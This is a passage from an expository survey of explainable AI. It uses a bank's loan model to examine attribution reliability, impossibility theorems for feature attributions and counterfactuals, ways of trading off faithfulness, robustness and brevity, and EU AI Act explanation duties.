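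The auditor's task is much easier if the bank lets her submit invented applications. She can then place as many as she likes inside the region, or change only the postcode and see how this affects the score. But this access lets her learn about the model directly, so she has less need for the bank's explanations. She could also use the access to copy the model, so the bank will want her to keep the results secret, like the disputed trade secrets in case C-203/22.

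Even a perfect consistency check would catch only false explanations. The attributions that compare the applicant with her own district would pass because they are correct.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Safety raises a different problem, because an explanation can fail without anyone meaning to deceive. Suppose the bank trained its model on applicants with debts of up to €40,000, and a property developer applies with debts of €400,000. Two models may give ordinary applicants similar scores but give him very different ones. A linear model subtracts 0.02 for every €1,000 of debt, so debt is by far the most important feature in his score. A decision tree may have no dividing point above €40,000, so that any larger debt gives the same score and a gradient assigns debt no influence.

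Both explanations can be perfectly faithful, but neither is evidence about whether he will repay, because neither model was trained on anyone like him. They also look just like explanations for ordinary applicants. A separate check on whether his application resembles the training data would be more useful, and could be used to refer his case to a loan officer.

Unfamiliar inputs can affect explanations of ordinary applicants too. LIME and SHAP change features and observe the model's output. If they combine one person's age with another's job history, they can create a 20-year-old who has been in the same job for fifteen years. The attribution then partly depends on how the model treats people who cannot exist. Shokri and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad and similar methods reveal less about the training data because they use unfamiliar inputs. They warn that the inputs that may protect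 privacy can also make the explanations less faithful. Faithfulness tests that remove features have the same problem, because they can create unfamiliar inputs such as the man with a long career and no income in the earlier example.

There is less direct evidence on how reliable explanations remain when the data change. Zhang and colleagues propose stress tests on shifted data for both models and explanations, but the work they cite, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, measures how well classifiers recognise corrupted images and doesn't test explanations. Szandala and Raczkowski's monitoring experiments are more relevant, but they tested whether changes in explanations warned of failure, not whether the explanations remained accurate.

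The bank could test this on its own model by checking how well the attributions predict changes in score, first for ordinary applicants and then for unusual ones. It would also have to compare the scores with repayment records, because the attributions can predict changes in score well even when the model is wrong about every unusual applicant.

### Does performance depend on security and safety?

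In Zhang and colleagues' graph for human oversight, performance depends on resilience, their term for security and safety together, and resilience depends on model robustness. Whether they are right about performance depends on whose performance they mean.

A system can be accurate under normal conditions without being secure. In experiments by Bhusal and others, an ordinary image classifier performed well on undisturbed images but was not secure, and training it to resist attacks made it less accurate on those images.

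If performance means average accuracy in use, the link depends on how common attacks are. Let q be the share of inputs that someone has tampered with. With the accuracy figures from those experiments, the robust classifier does better when

80.5(1 − q) + 54.3q > 90.9(1 − q) + 4.8q

which means when q is above about 17 percent. Below that, the protection costs more correct answers than it saves. If each mistake under attack does five times as much damage as an ordinary one, the break-even point falls to 4 percent. A bank that faces organised fraud may want the robust model, while a program that sorts holiday photographs probably does not.

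Performance requires resistance to attack by definition only if it means accuracy under attack. Stolen passwords or a broken data feed can also cause an accurate model to make bad decisions, and an accuracy figure is weak evidence of performance if someone could have altered the test data. These are good reasons to protect the system, but not every improvement in performance requires better protection. The bank could make its model more accurate by correcting old income records, even if its security stayed weak.

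Other protections can also lower performance. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, report that differential privacy usually reduces accuracy a little, but can reduce it much more for minorities with few records in the data. Training a model to resist attacks may improve accuracy when there is little training data, because it reduces memorisation, but is likely to lower accuracy when there is plenty.

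The second link, from model robustness to resilience, is causal at most. A robust model is harder to fool with altered inputs, which is part of security, but robustness is not sufficient for resilience. A model that approves everyone is perfectly robust but ruins the bank, and a linear model with tiny weights is robust but reveals all of them in a single gradient. Robustness is not necessary either. If a mistyped income could change a decision, the bank can ask for a payslip, and a loan officer can review large loans. These checks catch many of the errors even though the model remains fragile.

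The explanation's own performance is a separate matter. Protection helps when it stops someone from tampering with the explanations or feeding false data into them, but it hurts when added noise turns the advice to pay off €3,000 into a suggestion that barely changes the applicant's score. The same measure can therefore make the bank's system more secure and its explanations less useful, which a graph with a single box for performance cannot show.

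## Which goals cannot all be met at once?

When two goals conflict in an experiment, a better method might still achieve both. For example, another way of training might avoid the loss of accuracy that Bhusal and colleagues found with adversarial training. An impossibility theorem, however, applies to every method that fits its definitions, including methods nobody has invented yet. The only ways around it are to give up one of the goals, change a definition or reject an assumption, and for several of the theorems below, this can be done with little loss.

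### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

Suppose the bank wants to rank the features of its loan model by importance, measured as the average size of each feature's attribution across all applicants. *The Attribution Impossibility* considers three requirements for such a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could produce, whatever the random seed.
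- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

No ranking can meet all three if retraining can reverse the order of two features. The proof is short:

1. Debt has a larger attribution than job tenure in March's model and a smaller one in April's.
2. A complete ranking must put one of them first. Suppose it is debt.
3. A stable ranking must also put debt first in April.
4. A ranking that is faithful to April's model must put job tenure first, which is a contradiction.

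Starting with job tenure in step 2 leads to the same contradiction with March's model.

The assumption one could reject is the reversal in step 1, known as the Rashomon property after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. This assumption is easiest to justify when two features are correlated and equally useful. Swapping their roles in a model that relies mainly on debt then produces an equally accurate model that relies mainly on job tenure. A random training procedure that favours neither feature should produce each kind of model half the time.

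Correlation alone does not make the order of two features' importance unstable, although the paper's subtitle suggests that it does. In data from the American lender Lending Club, borrowers' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much and the order was stable. In a breast cancer dataset, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance swapped places in 48 percent of comparisons between models.

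Training without randomness also avoids reversals, but only if the data stay the same. When the researchers fixed the seed and trained each of 50 models on a different 80 percent of the breast cancer records, 45 of the 435 feature pairs were still unstable.

### How unevenly one model divides the credit

The paper also estimates how far apart two equally useful features can end up in a single model. It does this for gradient boosting, a common method that builds decision trees one after another, with each new tree correcting the errors that remain. Whichever feature the first tree uses takes the credit for the information that both features contain. The other feature can contribute only what is left, which is a share 1 − r² of its variance if the correlation is r. The ratio between their attributions is then

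1 / (1 − r²)

For a correlation of 0.9, this is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. One feature would look about five times as important as the other, and retraining could reverse their ranking.

The measured ratios were much smaller. At a correlation of 0.9, they ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. One reason is that the formula assumes a tree captures all the information in a feature. A tree with a single split only separates high values from low ones, so it captures about 64 percent of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Multiplying r² by 0.64 lowers the predicted ratio to about 2.1, close to the 2.0 measured for such trees.

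The ratio also depends on the type of model. Lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest, has an infinite ratio in theory. In a random forest, which trains its trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. But two features of nearly equal importance can still swap ranks from one forest to the next.

### How common reversals are

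To find out how often this happens, the researchers trained 20 gradient-boosting models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. For each pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, they checked which feature each model ranked higher. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10 percent of the models disagreed with the majority about any pair. Fifty-two datasets (68 percent) were unstable. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for those with 20 or more.

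*The Attribution Impossibility* presents 68 percent as a conservative figure, because testing 20 models often fails to detect a pair whose true rate of disagreement is close to 10 percent. But a dataset counts as unstable if even one pair crosses the threshold, which pushes the figure up. A pair with a true rate of only 5 percent crosses it by chance about 8 percent of the time, so a dataset with 30 such pairs, varying independently, would count as unstable about nine times in ten. The survey shows that reversals are common, but not how much of a typical ranking they affect.

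The proofs themselves are more certain. They are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean accepted 305 theorems and lemmas. The main theorem assumes only that reversals occur. The formula for the ratio needs further assumptions about how boosting chooses its splits, and writing these out in Lean exposed two contradictions in an earlier version. But Lean cannot check whether assumptions describe real models, so a correctly proved formula can still overestimate the measured ratios two- to fourfold.

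### Averaging over 25 models

The paper proposes giving up completeness. Using a procedure called DASH, the bank would train about 25 models and average each feature's importance across them. If half the models give debt an importance of 0.12 and job tenure 0.06, and the other half give the reverse, both features average 0.09 and the bank reports a tie. Real averages are rarely identical, so the bank also needs a statistical test to decide which differences are too small to count.

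The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are. Let Δ be the true difference in their average importance and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. To get the order right 95 percent of the time, the bank needs about

M = 2.71 σ²/Δ²

models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the two size measurements in the breast cancer data, Δ is only about 0.15σ, so the formula gives 120.

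In one experiment on artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced reversals to below 1 percent, and in another from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. For the two breast cancer measurements, the rate was still 30 percent with 25 models. The paper reports that it fell to zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so that figure probably comes from a single average.

### Must two models have the same explanation?

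Dembinsky and colleagues reject the demand that different models have similar explanations. They are right in the case of the refused applicant, because one particular model refused her, and she learns more about that refusal from a faithful explanation of that model than from an average over 25 models.

*The Attribution Impossibility* nevertheless recommends using the average in the notices that American lenders must send, and naming tied features as joint reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law requires the actual basis of the decision. If they are right, this recommendation is doubtful. If the bank's model relied on debt and hardly used job tenure, a notice naming both as joint reasons would be stable but misleading.

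Stability matters when someone draws a conclusion about more than one model. A medical researcher who names the best predictor of a disease is making a claim about the disease, so it should not depend on a model's random seed. A regulator who approves the bank's training procedure needs to know what next month's model might rely on.

In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and 25 models, 43 percent of refused applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. Each reason could be faithful to its own model. Applicants would complain that chance decided which model assessed them, and averaging the explanations would not change that. The theorem therefore limits what people can infer from a single model, but it does not show that an explanation of that model is defective.

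### Fairness audits

The theorem implies that the result of an audit based on feature rankings can depend on the seed used to train the model. Suppose a regulator suspects the bank of using postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, and checks whether postcode ranks above income. If postcode and income are correlated and equally important, postcode will rank higher for about half of all seeds. Audits of two separately trained models will then reach opposite conclusions half the time. If the regulator checks three such pairs of features and their rankings vary independently, the two audits will agree on all three only one time in eight.

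*The Attribution Impossibility* calls the audit's conclusion a coin flip, but the randomness comes from training. Two auditors who examine the same finished model will agree if they use the same method and it computes attributions exactly. But an audit of March's model may be wrong about the model retrained in April. A bank could also retrain until postcode ranked below income, which would take two attempts on average. The chosen model would rely less on postcode, but since income carries much of the same information, the refusal rate in the district might barely change.

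The theorem does not affect audits that avoid rankings, such as those that compare refusal rates or change only the postcode. Both tests are practical to repeat for every new model. Averaging attributions over many models is useful if the regulator wants to assess the training procedure as a whole.

### Advice that points two ways

Recourse can conflict with explanation robustness even if the model never changes. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) consider a person who can change her input by a limited amount. They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that would get her the result she wants whenever such a change is within her reach. They call it robust if it is continuous, so that the explanation never jumps when the input changes slightly. They prove, under mild conditions,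 that for any measure of what the person wants there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

The problem arises for someone between two decision boundaries. Suppose the bank approves loans of up to €5,000, which carry little risk, and loans of €9,000 or more, which it secures on the borrower's car. It refuses everything in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by up to €2,500.

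| Amount requested | Can she go down to €5,000? | Can she go up to €9,000? | The explanation must point |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6,000 | Yes | No | Down |
| €7,000 | Yes | Yes | Down or up |
| €8,000 | No | Yes | Up |

The explanation is a negative number at €6,000 and a positive number at €8,000. If it changes without a jump, it must be zero somewhere in between. An applicant at that point would get no advice, even though she could get a loan by changing the amount, so an explanation that helps everyone has to jump.

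This conflict occurs even for a gentle curve such as f(x) = x², whereas the conflict between robustness and faithfulness disappears when a model has little curvature. A person at x = 0 can raise their score by moving in either direction, but SmoothGrad gives 2x as the explanation, which is zero there and so indicates neither direction.

Fokkema and colleagues also found the problem in a program that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, darkening the background would have helped, but LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps, and following them would not have changed the result.

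The easiest assumption to drop is that an explanation must give a single direction. If the bank tells everyone in the gap to ask for either €5,000 or €9,000, neighbouring applicants get the same advice and at least one option works for each of them. The bank can also avoid the conflict by using a model whose approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. Each applicant then has only one nearest approved input, and it changes gradually as the applicant's details change. Linear models meet this condition, but most complex models do not.

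The bank could also accept the jump. Applicants asking for €6,990 and €7,010 might get opposite advice, but both would get a loan by following it. Fokkema and colleagues consider recourse the primary goal here and robustness secondary. Robustness would not help anyone in this example, because the applicants really do have two good choices.

### Attributions that add up

Attributions that add up, as SHAP values do, can be useless for predicting what happens when an input changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties:

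- Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for some comparison data. It has nothing to do with ties in a ranking.
- Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

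Suppose a loan officer uses the attribution for income to judge whether earning more would raise or lower an applicant's score. She wants a rule that recognises both kinds of model. Its sensitivity is the probability of recognising a model where the score falls, and its specificity is the probability of recognising one where it rises, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

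specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

A small example illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose income is the only feature, and the bank compares the refused applicant, who earns €30,000, with six typical incomes: €29,000, €30,000, €31,000 and three much higher ones.

| Model | Score at €29,000 | At €30,000 | At €31,000 | At each higher income | Average | Attribution at €30,000 |
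|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.66 | −0.14 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.66 | −0.14 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.56 | −0.04 |

A small pay rise helps her under model A and hurts her under model B, but the attribution is the same. Models A and C give the same results for her and people like her, but their attributions differ because the models differ for people who earn far more. When there are several features, the proof uses linearity to apply the same trick to one feature at a time.

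This theorem shows that we can infer little from attributions that satisfy both completeness and linearity. *The Attribution Impossibility* wrongly describes it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, even though SHAP has both.

The result assumes that the model could be almost any piecewise linear function, as a neural network can. It may not apply when the model is known to be simpler. In a linear model, the attributions do reveal the effect of a change, and Günther and colleagues' positive result for SHAP also depends on knowing a limit on the model's complexity.

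The theorem concerns the least favourable model, which may be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions revealed in which direction a feature moved the output, and whether it had much effect at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The experiments make the theorem harder to dismiss as a worst case, although they cover only small networks and two tasks.

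The best way around the problem is to test the model directly. The bank can learn whether a pay rise would help by raising the income on the application and reading the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough such queries will reveal whether the model responds to a feature, provided there is a known limit on its slope. That limit alone does not make the attributions reliable. Direct testing requires many queries when many features change together. In their example with ten features, detecting a response more than 90 percent of the time takes about 20,000 evaluations.

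An earlier theorem explains part of the difficulty. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) shows that a saliency map for a model made of linear pieces cannot, in general, meet two goals at once. First, the map and the input together must determine the model's output. Second, the map must depend only on which linear piece contains the input, not on where in the piece the input lies. With D features, each piece has D weights and a constant, so it takes D + 1 numbers to describe, but the map has only D. Different pieces must therefore share a map, and that map cannot give the right output for all of them. Strictly, a map could get around this limit by packing two numbers into one with interleaved digits, but nobody could use such a map.

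Integrated Gradients satisfies the first property but not the second. Srinivas and Fleuret give a model that equals 3x₁ + x₂ when both features are above 1, and x₁ + 3x₂ when neither is. With (0, 0) as the reference, the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 10 and 6 at the input (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The attributions rank x₁ higher at the first input and x₂ higher at the second, although the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at both.

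The conflict disappears for a purely linear model or a standard network without constants. For other models, an explanation can have both properties if it provides more numbers. Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradients do this by also assigning attributions to the constants inside the network. But the conflict returns when they combine these numbers into a single picture with one value per pixel.

### Seven impossible sets of demands on counterfactuals

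Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine properties, or axioms, that people might want from a method for generating counterfactuals. They identify seven sets of axioms that no method can satisfy. One set contains three axioms:

- Success: every decision gets at least one explanation.
- Non-Triviality: no explanation is empty.
- Coreness: an explanation names only values shared by every case with the same decision.

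Their example is a program that decides where to take a friend:

| | Friend likes climbing | Friend likes reading | Friend likes skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

Every trip to the beach happens in hot weather, so "if it had not been hot, we would not have gone to the beach" meets all three axioms. The program chooses the mountain in two cases that have no value in common: mild weather with a climber, and freezing weather with a skier. For a trip to the mountain, any method must therefore break one axiom by giving no explanation, giving an empty one, or naming a value that the two cases do not share.

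Coreness is the natural goal to drop, because it requires a reason that holds for every case with the same decision. Without it, a method could identify the temperature as a reason on a mild day with a climber, since any other temperature would have led to the beach or the cinema.

Most existing methods give a more modest answer. For example, a friend who likes reading goes to the cinema on a freezing day, but would have gone to the mountain if he liked skiing. This is true only for that day, because on a mild day a skier would still go to the cinema. Two people with the same decision may therefore need different explanations. This also follows from another of the seven sets, since if every decision must get a non-empty explanation that names only new values, people with the same decision cannot always get the same explanations.

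Amgoud and Cooper also prove that a method exists for every combination of axioms that their results do not exclude. A designer can therefore tell exactly which combinations are possible. The framework assumes a finite number of features and values, so a bank would have to describe income in fixed steps, such as whole euros.

### How far each theorem reaches

Only Suzuki and Wang's inequality covers explanations of every form, and they contrast it with results limited to attributions. The trilemma in *The Attribution Impossibility* applies only to rankings, but it holds for any method of calculating them. Each of the other theorems covers a narrower family.

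| Theorem | What it covers | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and Wang | Any completely faithful explanation of a good model on a complex task | Short explanations of the parts that matter |
| *The Attribution Impossibility* | Rankings of features whose order retraining can reverse | A faithful ranking for each model, or a stable one with ties |
| Fokkema and colleagues | Attributions and counterfactuals that give one direction | Several options, or a model with a convex region of approved inputs |
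| Bilodeau and colleagues | Complete and linear attributions, such as SHAP | Direct tests of the model, or attributions for models known to be simple |
| Srinivas and Fleuret | Maps with one number per feature | Attributions that include the model's constants |
| Amgoud and Cooper | Counterfactuals for features with finitely many values | Every combination of axioms not ruled out |

Several of these ways around the conflicts require giving people more information, such as a second option or attributions for a network's constants. A second option adds one line to a loan refusal letter, but for a large language model the extra information soon becomes more than anyone can read.

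## How should conflicts between goals be settled for a given use?

Impossibility theorems rule out some combinations of goals, but they don't determine which goal a bank should give up. Suppose the bank tests three explanation methods for its refusal letters and scores each from 0 to 1 on three goals. Faithfulness is the share of test cases in which changing the main stated reason moves the applicant's score in the direction the explanation implies. Robustness is the share of slightly altered applications for which the main reason stays the same. Brevity is higher for shorter letters.

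| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

### Three ways to choose

The bank could set minimum levels, such as 0.70 for faithfulness, 0.60 for robustness and 0.50 for brevity. A fails on robustness and B on faithfulness, so the bank would choose C.

The bank could instead weight the scores and add them up. With equal weights, A gets 0.60, B gets 0.80 and C gets 0.67, so it would choose B.

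Or it could discard a method only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The remaining methods are called the Pareto set. All three methods here belong to it, because each is better than any other on some goal. A fourth method with scores of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55 would be discarded, because C scores higher on all three goals.

No set of weights gives C the highest total on its own. The average of A's and B's scores is 0.75, 0.65 and 0.70, which equals C's scores on the first two goals and exceeds its score on brevity, so at least one of A and B always totals as much as C or more. A bank that wants a balanced method may therefore never find it by adding up weighted scores.

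The result also depends on the scale used for the scores. If faithfulness gets half the weight and the other two goals a quarter each, B beats A by 0.75 to 0.675. But guessing the direction at random would score 0.50 on this faithfulness test. If the bank rescales the test so that guessing scores 0, A's faithfulness becomes 0.80 and B's 0.20, and A beats B by 0.625 to 0.55 with the same weights. Dembinsky and colleagues found proposals for comparing scores with random or perfect baselines and for combining scores by weighted sums or harmonic means, but no consensus on any of these.

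### Keeping several options open

In 2020, Dandl and others used the third rule to generate counterfactuals. Their method scores each candidate on four goals: how close the model's output is to the desired one, how close the candidate is to the person's real details, how few features it changes, and how much it resembles real cases in the data. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly alters and recombines a group of candidates, keeping those that no other candidate beats.

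For the refused applicant, the results might include paying off €3,000, or paying off €1,500 and staying in her job for four more months. The first option changes fewer features, but the second may be easier for her. She can choose for herself, so the bank does not have to decide in advance how many euros a month of waiting is worth.

The bank cannot also use these goals as an independent test of the advice. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a metric may stop being a reliable measure of quality once a method optimises for it. The bank would learn more by counting the applicants who followed the advice and then got a loan.

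Developers can also build several goals into a model's training and measure what they lose by doing so. In Bhusal and others' experiments, robust training with smoothing lowered accuracy on undisturbed images by about 10 percentage points.

Keeping every unbeaten option narrows the choice less as the number of goals grows. If ten methods have random, unrelated scores, an average of about three remain with two goals, five with three goals and seven with four. Fewer remain if methods that do well on one goal also tend to do well on the others.

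### Do the scores move together?

Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing usually improved both robustness and faithfulness, but Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made saliency maps sparser while worsening their relative output stability. These experiments compared a few methods on particular datasets, so they do not give the bank a general correlation to use. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test the metrics they reviewed against one another, and they call for research into when metrics agree.

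Metrics for the same goal can also disagree. Tomsett and others (2020) reported that faithfulness metrics for saliency maps could be statistically unreliable and inconsistent, so rankings based on them may be untrustworthy. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an explanation method may pass some faithfulness tests and fail others because the tests measure different things.

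Such disagreement is a serious problem for weighting, because the more weight the bank gives faithfulness, the more its choice depends on which test it uses. Suppose the bank also tests how often the stated reasons would be enough on their own for a refusal, and A scores 0.60 and B 0.80. If faithfulness has a third of the weight, B beats A on either test. If faithfulness has 80 percent of the weight and the other goals 10 percent each, A wins by 0.81 to 0.66 on the first test and B wins by 0.82 to 0.57 on the second.

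Averaging the two test scores gives 0.75 for A and 0.70 for B, which makes them look similar even though each is much better at a different job. The bank should first decide whether it needs its letters to predict the effect of a change or to give sufficient grounds for the refusal.

Metrics that agree closely cause a different problem. If the bank measures brevity by counting both words and reasons, and weights all its metrics equally, it unintentionally makes brevity more important and reduces the weight of faithfulness from a third to a quarter.

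Moshkovitz and colleagues propose checking whether a metric predicts how well people do a particular task. They would treat the value of stability or sparsity as a hypothesis to test for each use. The bank could vary the length of its explanations, count how many of the model's errors loan officers catch, and use the result to decide how much weight to give brevity. That weight would apply only to similar officers doing similar work.

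### State the requirements first

*Position*, which appeared at a machine learning conference in July 2026, argues that researchers have wrongly developed methods before settling what the methods are for. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to analyse 617 papers from three leading conferences and found that 77 percent proposed a new method, while 11 percent formally defined a goal for explanations and 11 percent included a user study. They checked only 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 22, so these percentages are approximate.

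They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, about three quarters found explanations at least moderately helpful, although people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond.

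One objection is that deep learning also advanced through trial and error before there was much theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning, unlike explanation research, had clear measures of progress, such as predictive accuracy. They want papers to define the goal, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal, name a real application and evaluate the explanation with its intended users. They do not want to stop the development of new methods.

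The right requirements depend on who will use the explanation:

| User | Question | Most important | Less important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer finding faults | What caused this error? | Faithfulness, speed across many tests | Plain language |
| Overseer with seconds to act | Should I stop this? | Speed, brevity, a clear action | Coverage of the whole model |
| Auditor | Does the system meet the rules? | Faithfulness, repeatability, protection against manipulation | Brevity |
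| Affected person | Was this decision right, and what can I do? | Faithfulness, understandability, useful advice | Technical detail |

Suppose a bank employee has ten seconds to stop a suspicious payment. If the explanation takes eight seconds to compute, she has two seconds to read it and act. A less precise explanation that takes one second may be better, and a simple warning that the payment is unlike anything in the training data may be better still. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be faithful when someone only wants to know whether to rely on one output. The employee would still need other evidence that the warning is reliable.

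A developer can read long technical output, but may need to generate hundreds of explanations in an afternoon. *Position* recommends prioritizing computational efficiency for interactive debugging and robustness for regulatory audits. For an auditor, robustness should mean that repeating a test gives the same result, not that the method hides real differences in how the model treats similar applicants.

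The affected person needs advice she can act on. Sokol and Flach give the example of a bank that could base a counterfactual on a customer's age or on her number of active loans. Both explanations may be faithful, but she can act only on the second, by paying off a loan.

Their fact sheets are a practical way to record such requirements. Each sheet describes an explanation method under five headings:

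- Functional requirements cover what the method can explain, for which models, and how much computing it needs.
- Operational requirements cover the audience, the purpose and how people interact with the explanation.
- Usability covers qualities such as soundness, completeness, brevity and actionability.
- Safety covers leaks of information, misuse and whether explanations stay consistent.
- Validation covers user studies and artificial tests.

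A designer can fill in the sheet before building a method, and a buyer can use it to compare finished methods. Sokol and Flach advise stating whether each entry describes the method in theory or a particular implementation, because an implementation can lose properties that the theory guarantees. The bank's sheet for C might show that it suits applicants without technical training but has never been tested in a user study.

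The sheets do not settle conflicts by themselves. Sokol and Flach acknowledge that many of the properties cannot be achieved together and that their importance depends on the application and audience. They note that Kulesza and others recommended completeness over soundness when the two conflict, but that other researchers consider this unsuitable as a general rule. An applicant contesting a refusal has good reason to prefer soundness over completeness, since one true reason is more useful to her than a full list containing a false one.

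### Where the law sets a minimum

The European Union's AI Act limits which trades a company may make when a system is "high-risk". This category includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, so it would cover the bank's loan model. Four articles matter most here:

| Article | What it requires | Date for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | Date for AI in regulated products |
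|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output, with clear and complete instructions | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively, including by overriding or stopping it | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
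| 86 | Clear and meaningful explanations for people whom certain decisions affect | 2 August 2026 | Not covered |

The first three articles would have applied to Annex III systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 86 kept its original date because it is in a different chapter of the Act.

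Articles 13 to 15 place duties mainly on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed. Article 13 does not require SHAP or any other particular method. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 requires the system to be robust, not its explanations, so method B's 0.90 for explanation robustness would not help the bank meet that requirement.

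Article 86 makes the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, responsible for explaining a decision. According to the text in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the person affected can ask about the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions a loan officer makes based on the model's score, as well as fully automated ones.

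It is less clear what Article 86 gives the applicant today. It applies to high-risk systems, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed to December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless the system's design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption applies to everything in the Act except its bans on certain practices, so it could also limit Article 86. The applicant's data protection rights, which the Court of Justice interpreted in case C-203/22, do not depend on these dates.

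The Act sets minimum requirements but states few of them as numbers. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and technical standards should help companies work out what that means. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published. Until the others are published, the bank has to choose its own minimum levels and be ready to justify them.

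For AI in regulated products, the 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 13 to 15, where other product law provides equal or better protection. A manufacturer may then meet a duty through that law instead, but it cannot make up for poor human oversight with a faster explanation.

### Should duties have weights at all?

A common objection to weighting is that it lets moral and legal duties be traded against other goals, since enough of one goal in a weighted sum can make up for a shortfall in any other. With equal weights, the bank chose B, although B's main reason failed the faithfulness test in 40 cases out of 100. The short letters benefit everyone who reads them, but they do not compensate the applicants who receive a false reason. Those applicants have a claim to the truth about their own cases, and other people's convenience does not cancel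 it. Zhang and colleagues' classification of goals is meant to prevent this kind of trade.

Defenders of weighting can reply that setting minimum levels also involves trade-offs. A minimum of 0.70 for faithfulness still allows 30 failures in 100, and someone chose it over 0.80. Duties can also conflict, and someone then has to weigh them, as with the right to information and trade secrets in case C-203/22. People who refuse to use weights still have to make such decisions, and the decisions may be harder to see.

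People do have to weigh duties when they set the minimum, but it doesn't follow that the bank may trade a duty away afterwards. Legislators and courts should set the minimum where they can, and the bank should publish its reasons for any minimum it sets itself. The bank can then discard the methods that don't meet the minimum and use weights only to choose among the rest.

The bank also needs enough tests to know which methods pass. If C's 0.75 comes from 100 cases, its true rate could plausibly be from 0.67 to 0.83, so C might be below the minimum of 0.70. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to 0.72 to 0.78.

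Sometimes no method meets every minimum. If the bank raised the minimum for faithfulness to 0.80, only A would meet it, and A fails on robustness. Lowering the minimum until some method qualified would defeat its purpose. The bank could instead try a model simple enough to understand without a separate explanation method, which Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer where feasible. If a printed table of points predicts repayment about as well as the current model, the bank can give each applicant exact reasons in a short letter. If no simple model is good enough, the bank can leave these decisions to its loan officers until it has a method that passes.
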